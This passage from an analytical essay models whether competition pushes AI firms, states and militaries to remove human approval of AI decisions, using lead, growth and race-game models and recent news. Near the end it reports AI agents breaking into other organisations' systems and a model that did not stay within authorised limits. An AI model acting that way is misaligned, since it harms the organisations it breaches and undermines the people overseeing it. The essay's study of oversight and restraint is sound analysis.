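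Rivals also have to recognise that they need to change, and an opponent can hide that it has stopped requiring human approval more easily than it can hide a new battleship. The needle gun's history suggests that rivals may not be persuaded even when they know about a new technology. Other armies mostly did not copy the gun for 25 years, until Prussia had defeated a great power with it.

AI that improves itself has no clear precedent in these cases, because people had to invent and build each improvement. The nearest parallel may be fifteenth-century artillery. Rich states used cannon to conquer weaker neighbours, and the new territory gave them more money for cannon. Krepinevich describes this as "a kind of snowball effect" that helped the French and Spanish crowns centralise power. In the sixteenth century, engineers responded by building fortresses with low, thick walls that could hold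 out for months or years.

The defenders had decades to find that answer, because rulers needed years to raise taxes, cast guns and besiege towns. If AI shortened each round of improvement from years to weeks, the leader's *W* could shrink with every round. Rivals with their own AI might also find countermeasures faster, but we can't tell from the history of weapons that developed more slowly which side would gain more from the faster pace.

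## How fast a lead grows and how long it lasts

A company that keeps human approval might start ahead of a rival that delegates everything. Suppose it is *L* months ahead, meaning that the rival needs *L* months at its own speed to reach the leader's present position. If the leader moves at *r* times the rival's speed, the rival draws level after

*L* / (1 − *r*)

months. With a six-month lead, this takes 60 months if *r* is 0.9, 30 months if it is 0.8 and 12 months if it is 0.5. A leader that loses a tenth of its speed to approvals therefore has five years to find quicker ones, while a leader that loses half has only a year.

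This calculation assumes that each company's speed is independent of the others'. But a follower gets part of its speed from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer.

### Why copying slows near the front

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion from the leader. In the simplest version of the model, the gap *G* between them changes each month by

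*ν* − *a* − *δG*

where *ν* is the leader's speed, *a* is the progress the follower makes through its own research, and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month.

Suppose the follower is 60 units of capability behind and advances 10 units a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from copying. It is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because copying brings less each month. After six months it has made up 41 of the 60 units but is advancing only about 4.5 a month.

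The same effect protects a leader that slows down. If the leader advances 5 units a month, half the follower's initial speed, the follower never overtakes it in Gan's model. The gap shrinks towards (*ν* − *a*)/*δ*, or 22.5 units, where the follower's research and copying together only match the leader's speed. The follower would overtake after 12 months, as the earlier formula implies, if all 10 units of its initial monthly progress came from its own research. A restrained leader's prospects therefore depend on how much of its rival's speed comes from copying.

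Copying by rivals also limits the lead of an actor that hands all decisions to AI. Suppose this actor advances 10 units a month, a rival that keeps human approval advances 8 through its own research, and copying closes 10 per cent of the gap each month. If the two start level, the lead levels off at about 20 units, or two months of the leader's progress. Without copying, it would grow by 2 units every month for as long as those speeds held. If the leader halved the rate of copying through better security, its lead could reach four months.

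Gan's full model adds acceleration. In its scenario, AI developed at full speed goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months, while computing power doubles every six months. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts completely. A leader that keeps going can stay ahead indefinitely by using about 0.86 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable, compared with 50 per cent at full speed.

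This minimum is so low partly because, at the same level of capability, the follower's own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's at full speed. Gan also assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress. The leader therefore needs 0.131², or about 1.7 per cent, of its usual research computing to match the follower's pace. If it spends only 0.5 per cent of its total computing on research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

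Gan stresses that these numbers are illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 12 months are an assumption, not a prediction. Gan then calculated the rate of copying that would fit both figures. At that rate, copying would initially supply 81 per cent of the follower's progress, but nobody has measured this share.

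If a follower six months behind has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch a leader that has halted research, even without copying. By Gan's formula, the leader would have to research at full speed to be sure of staying ahead of such a follower indefinitely. Two AI companies with similar numbers of chips are probably closer to this case than to the main one, in which the follower is weaker.

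A lead can also become less secure without shrinking. If both sides pause for two years but keep installing chips, the capability gap stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it falls from 12 months to 5.7 months. However, a leader that is overtaken can regain its lead. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly continues and passes it. The leader then restarts with the extra computing power it has accumulated and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6.

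### How far behind followers have been

The gap between open-weight and closed AI models gives some evidence of how long followers take to catch up. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the models, while developers of closed models keep the parameters secret and sell access. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months.

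Followers take longer to catch up in some fields. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag in October 2026 was six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of whether models understand photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months, although the services that host open models for private tests may make them perform worse than they should.

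When the leading models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can be a large difference in capability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of difficult tests, matching the score that the closed model GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

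Open models also used to lag further behind closed ones. Open developers needed more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The leading closed model also changed quickly. On the same test, which asks models to solve unusual machine learning problems, two Anthropic models improved significantly on GPT-4 in March and June 2024, and by September o1-preview had far surpassed both.

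None of these comparisons isolates the effect of human approval, because the developers differed in computing power, staff and methods, and people made the main decisions at all of them. The lags also cover only released models, so a company that uses a new model in its own research for months before releasing it has a longer head start than public rankings show.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why followers can keep catching up with old models while the same large companies stay ahead. Better chips and algorithms make any given level of performance cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets smaller developers reproduce what only the leaders could once afford (the "access effect"). But the leaders benefit from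 the same improvements and can use their larger budgets to train better models (the "performance effect").

If this is right, much of a large company's lead comes from its spending on computing, and it can keep that part of the lead while its staff still approve decisions. A smaller rival that delegates all decisions to AI would have to use its computing power much more productively to make up the difference.

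### Whether AI research feeds itself

These leads were mostly temporary, but AI that improves itself could make future leads grow. Each new model helps its developer do research faster, but developers find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more research. Whether a lead grows depends on which effect is stronger.

A modest difference in how much AI helps with research can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose each improvement requires 50 per cent more research than the last. If each new model lets the company do 60 per cent more research a month, each improvement takes about 6 per cent less time than the one before, and after ten rounds an improvement takes roughly half as long as at the start. If each model adds only 40 per cent, an improvement takes about twice as long after ten rounds.

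As AI development speeds up, a lead of a fixed number of months becomes more valuable. A three-month lead is worth one model when a new model takes three months, and two when it takes six weeks. A fixed delay for approval likewise sets an actor back by more models as the cycle shortens.

Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research substantially. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, and METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. For research to keep accelerating after that doubling, each generation of models must speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of building the next.

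Evidence from other fields gives less reason to expect acceleration. Economists have found that research output per researcher is falling in many fields, even as spending rises. Later work attributes about half of the decline to the average researcher becoming less able as the profession grew. That cause would not apply to identical copies of a good AI researcher, but the causes of the other half might.

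The open-weight lag is a rough check on whether leads are already growing. If the leading companies' AI advances were greatly speeding up their further research, and the followers' were not, the followers should be falling further behind. Epoch AI's two estimates of the lag differ by only a month, and that difference could come from the dates and models compared. This isn't strong evidence against acceleration, though, because followers also use AI in their research and can copy some of the leaders' gains.

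### National growth with tools or agents

At the scale of a country, the RAND economist Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compares an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents can replace them. The report calls these Tool World and Agent World. In Tool World, output is

*Y* = *K*^*α* (*AH*)^(1 − *α*)

where *K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology, *H* is the number of human workers and *α* is 0.35. In Agent World it is

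*Y* = *K*^*α* (*A*(*H* + *ωN*))^(1 − *α*)

where *N* is the number of AI agents and each does the work of *ω* people. A country gets more agents by building more computing power. Agents also do research, which raises *A*, whereas in Tool World AI only makes human researchers more productive.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. For example, an agent might do the work of one person or ten. Annual growth averaged 5.8 per cent in Agent World and 2.0 per cent in Tool World, a gap of 3.8 percentage points, though the median gap was 2.6 points. By 2045 Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large. In about 2 per cent of the runs, it grew more slowly than Tool World's because the country had too little computing power and its agents were inefficient.

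The average size ratio is higher than the average growth gap alone would produce. An economy that grows at 5.8 per cent instead of 2.0 per cent is only about 2.1 times as large after 20 years. But growth compounds, so a few runs with explosive growth raise the average size far more than they raise the average growth rate. Suppose one run has no growth gap and another has a gap of 7.6 points. The average gap is still 3.8 points, but the size ratios are 1 and 4.2, which average 2.6. A country with the median gap ends up about 1.65 times as large, which is probably a better guide to a typical run.

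The gains rise sharply when AI agents make up 90 per cent or more of researchers. Sytsma gives inconsistent figures for the resulting growth advantage in 2045: over 15, at least 25 and more than 30 percentage points a year. Countries where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers gain little. Sytsma therefore suggests that cautious, partial adoption might miss most of the benefit and leave a country permanently behind.

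That conclusion is a doubtful argument against human approval. The model counts who does the research, so a country whose agents do 95 per cent of it would be above the threshold even if people approved every major project. The simulated countries also do not choose this share. It is high in runs where a given amount of computing power can run many agents, which is also the strongest predictor of fast growth. Those countries may be growing quickly because they can run so many agents, in which case a country that can run only a few could not get the same result by removing people from its laboratories.

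The model also favours agents by assuming that they are safe, do what people want and can substitute perfectly for human workers, and that nobody resists their adoption. It ties Tool World to the slow growth of the human population. Each scenario has only one economy, so no rival can copy the leader, trade with it or attack it. Sytsma describes the two worlds as extremes and does not forecast which is more likely.

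The 3.8 points are the gain from letting agents replace workers, and a country that keeps human approval could have most of that gain too. If requiring approval reduced its gain by a tenth, it would grow 0.38 points more slowly each year. After 20 years, the fully delegating country's economy would be about 7 per cent larger than its rival's, which is a lot of money but far from a decisive advantage.

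### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson describes a path from a modest economic lead to dominance in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same. But if AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can invest its output in more AI workers and robots, which produce more output to invest. Growth could then become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

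*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

in which an economy's growth rate is *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

In this equation, even a small advantage from full delegation eventually becomes overwhelming. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and full delegation raises one country's *k* by 10 per cent. The table compares this case with ordinary exponential growth, in which full delegation raises the growth rate by 10 per cent.

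| Growth of the fully delegating economy | Its share of joint output, exponential growth | Its share of joint output, superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 55 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 100-fold | 60 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 1,000-fold | 65 per cent | 99 per cent |

The example assumes that the countries don't trade with or copy each other, and that nothing stops growth from accelerating until one economy is hundreds of times larger. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly. Davidson writes that for one country to dominate this way, output would eventually have to double every couple of years, compared with roughly every 30 years in recent history.

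If other countries trade among themselves, the leader needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to keep their combined economy from outgrowing its own. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks reaching the required share is plausible, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 per cent. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* suggests that AI could widen the gap between countries as industrialisation did.

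The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. An American company with very capable AI would want to sell its services to German manufacturers, who have factories and skilled workers. The new robots would then be made in Germany, where others could study them. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether it would make that effort.

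A rival that keeps human approval would have its own AI to study the leader's products, so it would lose only the time people took to approve the copy. Copying might be too slow to matter if the rival lacked comparable AI. If the leader invented things 100 times as fast as people do, and the rival's engineers needed six months to take a product apart and reproduce it, their copy would be obsolete when it appeared.

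Another reply is that economic size does not overcome nuclear deterrence. The American economy is many times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot impose its will on Russia. Forethought considers only economic growth, not military action. An actor whose economy grew large enough might eventually develop a way to disable its opponents' nuclear weapons, but those opponents would have a strong reason to act first.

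Davidson also considers a single company, which might coordinate better than a country and refuse sales that would help its rivals. If it started with $1 trillion in robots and factories and these doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital he estimates for the rest of the world. He expects physical capital to double only about once a year at first, and considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would also need a monopoly on the best AI and a government willing to let it keep growing.

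### Firms, states and militaries

A firm can gain a lead within one product cycle and lose it in the next. Pilz and colleagues point out that the firm's advantage may outlast its technical lead if customers find it hard to switch or if its size lowers its costs. They add that a small lead can bring very large rewards where competitors' systems face one another directly, as in trading. In most other markets, a restrained firm that is four months behind can still sell a slightly worse or cheaper product.

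A state's economic lead grows much more slowly under ordinary growth. At Sytsma's median growth gap of 2.6 percentage points a year, two economies that start out equal differ by only about 13 per cent after five years, so a restrained country would have time to notice and change its policy. Under superexponential growth, the longer it waited, the less time it would have to respond.

As in the historical cases, a military lead matters most when its holder can use it before rivals adapt. An attacker with a six-month lead in cyber capabilities can use it as soon as the software works, and could do lasting damage before rivals catch up. A six-month lead in drone design helps less if factories need a year to produce enough drones, because the opponent can copy or counter the design before most of the drones reach the front.

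## How strong the pressure to abandon restraint is

Full delegation spreads through competition only if rivals do better by copying it than by holding back. Suppose two competitors with equally good AI each decide whether to keep human approval. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both drop it, neither is faster but both let more errors through, so each gets 1. If only one drops it, that actor gains *E* in speed and competitive position and loses *C* through errors, exploitation and lost trust. It gets 3 + *E* − *C*, where *E* − *C* is its edge. The rival that keeps approval loses *D* and gets 3 − *D*.

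Against a restrained rival, delegating is better if *E* is larger than *C*. Against a rival that has already delegated, it is better if 3 − *D* is less than 1, so *D* must be larger than 2. These two conditions give four possible cases.

| Case | Conditions | Example (*E*, *C*, *D*) | Lone delegator gets | Restrained rival gets | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | *E* above *C*, *D* above 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 0 | Delegate, whatever the rival does |
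| Game of trust | *E* below *C*, *D* above 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 | Do the same as the rival |
| Chicken | *E* above *C*, *D* below 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | Do the opposite of the rival |
| Restraint is best | *E* below *C*, *D* below 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | Keep approval, whatever the rival does |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both competitors delegate and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept human approval. A penalty larger than *E* − *C* for delegating alone would change this, and so might the prospect of future rounds. If both competitors delegate permanently once a breach is noticed, a defector gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one, compared with continued restraint. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. If the rival needs two rounds to notice, the chance must be at least 58 per cent. But an actor that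 expects a decisive advantage expects no later rounds, so it has little reason to fear retaliation.

In the game of trust, neither competitor wants to delegate alone, but each will do so if it expects the other to. Let *q* be the chance that the rival delegates. Restraint is the better choice as long as *q* is below

(*C* − *E*) / (*C* − *E* + *D* − 2)

In the table's example, this threshold is one half. If falling behind meant domination by the rival, raising *D* from 3 to 12, the threshold would drop to about 9 per cent. An actor could then delegate out of mild suspicion, even though being the only one to delegate would make it worse off.

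Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the race to AGI is, or could become, a game of trust. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperating states could also share safety research and reduce the risk of war. The payoff for racing alone stays at 3, so no state would want to race against a restrained rival. They admit that this depends on states being able to check compliance with an agreement and enforce it.

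In a game of Chicken, competitors have an incentive to delegate first but not to follow. A bank that keeps human approval for large loans may lose some customers to a faster rival, but it would lose more if both banks lent carelessly. If the rival has clearly committed to delegating, the bank is better off keeping human approval. The danger is that both banks delegate at the same time, each expecting the other to hold back.

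Selective sign-off can change which game the competitors are playing. A rival that requires approval for only a few decisions is nearly as fast as the delegator, so both *E* and *D* are smaller. If selective sign-off reduces *E* from 2 to 0.5 and *D* from 3 to 1 while *C* stays at 1, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma and restraint is the best choice. High-speed trading firms can't use selective sign-off for individual orders, and all of the leading firms have automated them.

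### Models of technology races

In the two-player game, actors either keep approval or drop it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which they can give up safety by degrees. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

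Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* in which the team would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

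or when safety reaches its maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety, while a larger *μ* increases it, because skill then matters more than taking risks. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | *μ* | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
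| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80 per cent | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |

The percentages show how much the pressure depends on the contest, but they are not forecasts. If access to chips largely decides who leads in AI, *μ* is large and a company gains little by dropping human approval.

Part of the answer is also built into the model, which assumes that less safety always raises a team's score. In practice, cutting safety can slow a company down, for example when unchecked agents ruin a training run or managers have to halt work after an incident.

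Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. The better-performing state only has a better chance of winning, and how much better depends on the decisiveness of the race, *m*. If two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the chance that state 1 wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if it is 10 and 99 per cent if it is 50. States cut more corners in decisive races, because a small gain in performance then buys a large gain in the chance of victory.

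The history of the atomic bomb shows how confidence can increase the pressure to abandon restraint. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was achievable, and spending rose sharply. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and although calculations made this look improbable, he and some colleagues were still worried when the first test went ahead. If AI companies become similarly sure that the next few months of research will decide the contest, they will feel more pressure to remove human approval, whether or not they are right.

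Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, which allows the leader to be careful, but two states that learn they are almost level may both neglect safety. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, with high enmity, openness made the race safer when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The launch of the first Soviet satellite in 1957 revealed a close race, and the United States put more effort into its own delayed programme. But the researchers chose one historical case for each combination of openness and distance, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

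A laggard may also have little reason to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a weak laggard, or one whose rivalry with the leader is only moderately hostile, does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. A leader could then keep human approval without provoking the laggard to deploy. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader can sometimes get this restraint by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The bargain needs no outside enforcer because both sides prefer it to a race.

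These models deal with information about a rival's capability, not about whether it keeps human approval. A company may become less careful when it learns that a rival is only a month behind, but learning that the rival still requires human approval should make the company more careful, at least in a game of trust.

### When the edge is imaginary

Actors respond to the edge they think they have, so a mistaken belief can start the same race as a real advantage. Suppose that *E* is really 0.5, *C* is 1 and *D* is 3, which makes a game of trust. One government wrongly believes that *E* is 2, so it delegates, expecting a payoff of 4, but gets 2.5. Its rival now gets 0 and can raise that to 1 by delegating too. Both then get 1 instead of 3, even if the rival knew the true value of *E* all along.

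A government could easily overestimate how much speed it would gain by removing human approval, because most published figures compare AI with no AI. For example, the Air Force's AI wrote battle plans about 400 times as fast as people, but removing a two-minute human check would make that step only 16 times as fast, cutting it from 128 seconds to eight.

The missile gap of the late 1950s began with a similar overestimate. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Americans built missiles rapidly because they believed they were behind. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to their 40.

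The United States kept building these missiles after learning that the estimate was wrong. By 1965 it had more than 1,000, most of which it must have built after that discovery, so fear of a Soviet lead can't be the whole explanation. An arms programme creates factories, jobs and military plans that outlast the belief that started it. A company that has dismissed its reviewers could likewise find it hard to restore human approval, even after discovering that it had gained little by removing that step.

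Some people also benefit from the belief that restraint is a disadvantage. Abiri argues that technology companies prefer freedom to accountability, and that politicians like simple stories. He notes that OpenAI, while advising the American government on AI policy, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". A company can profit from such a warning and still be sincere and correct, but governments should not rely on companies to tell them how much of a disadvantage human approval creates.

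A country that wrongly believes its rival is racing can cause that rival to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study which found that neither China's public statements nor its known investments showed that it was racing to build AGI. If the United States raced anyway, China might conclude that it had to race too. The evidence is now more than a year old, and a secret programme would have left few traces.

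### Britain's rule on choosing targets

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In May 2026, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, some officials wanted to make that involvement optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but Britain must be able to remove the human when required, "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

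Carns's argument was about *D*, the harm to a restrained army that faces an unrestrained one. He did not claim that removing people had given anyone a measured advantage. Concern about this harm had been part of British planning for at least a year. The 2025 defence review said that Britain's competitors were unlikely to follow common ethical standards, according to an exchange in Parliament published by Westminster Brief. Some evidence supports this expectation. In July 2026 a Russian drone with no human involvement reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*.

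The debate shows more pressure to prepare for delegation than to delegate at once. Carns said that his views were consistent with existing policy and that Britain would follow its rules. But the phrase "context-appropriate" is loose enough that an army could substantially reduce human involvement without changing the policy. UA.News reports that Britain has joined a UN consensus on preparing a new instrument on autonomous weapons. Britain had earlier declined to join France, Germany and 40 other states in saying that draft rules were ready to negotiate, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36.

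In a game of trust, it is sensible to keep the ability to delegate decisions to AI and use it only if an enemy delegates. But *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on AI competition, warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. For example, Britain's government has announced £5 billion for drones in its *Defence investment plan oral statement*, and Russian planners could not tell from the drones alone whether a person would approve each attack.

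Other governments face the same pressure. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that other NATO members were debating whether to relax similar constraints and that the United States was pushing for fully autonomous weapons. But a senior American special operations officer urged care to ensure that AI would use violence only where commanders intended. He was concerned about *C*, which armed forces also have to bear.

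### A pledge withdrawn and pauses made alone

Anthropic gave way to competition more openly when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more capable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

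The new condition follows the logic of the game, because a company with a large lead can pause without losing its position, so *D* is small, while a company in a close race may lose its place. But if every company adopted the same condition, none would pause in a close race, which is when Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts the most dangerous corner-cutting. The policy was about pausing development, not human approval of each decision, so it is indirect evidence about full delegation. It does show that a company that presents itself as careful was unwilling to promise restraint that didn't depend on what its rivals did.

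Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Neither company waited for its competitors to agree, so competition did not force them to continue regardless of the consequences.

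The pauses have at least two possible explanations. The incidents may have convinced managers that *C* was higher than they had thought, or a few weeks' delay may have done too little harm to matter. A promise to keep human approval for years would be a harder test of restraint. Despite the pauses, OpenAI's agents did nearly twice as much work per human workday in November as in mid-August. People could still approve the important results, but they had more work to check.

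In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the proposal on evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

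These statements fit both a prisoner's dilemma and a game of trust. In either game, a company would prefer joint restraint to a race but would hesitate to slow down alone. A leading company might also want everyone to slow down because that would preserve its lead. The games differ only in what a company would do once it was confident that its rivals had slowed down. In a game of trust it would hold back willingly, so outside evaluators who reported what each company was doing might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma it would speed up, so the companies would also need penalties. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, even inspections and the threat of a response work only if monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.
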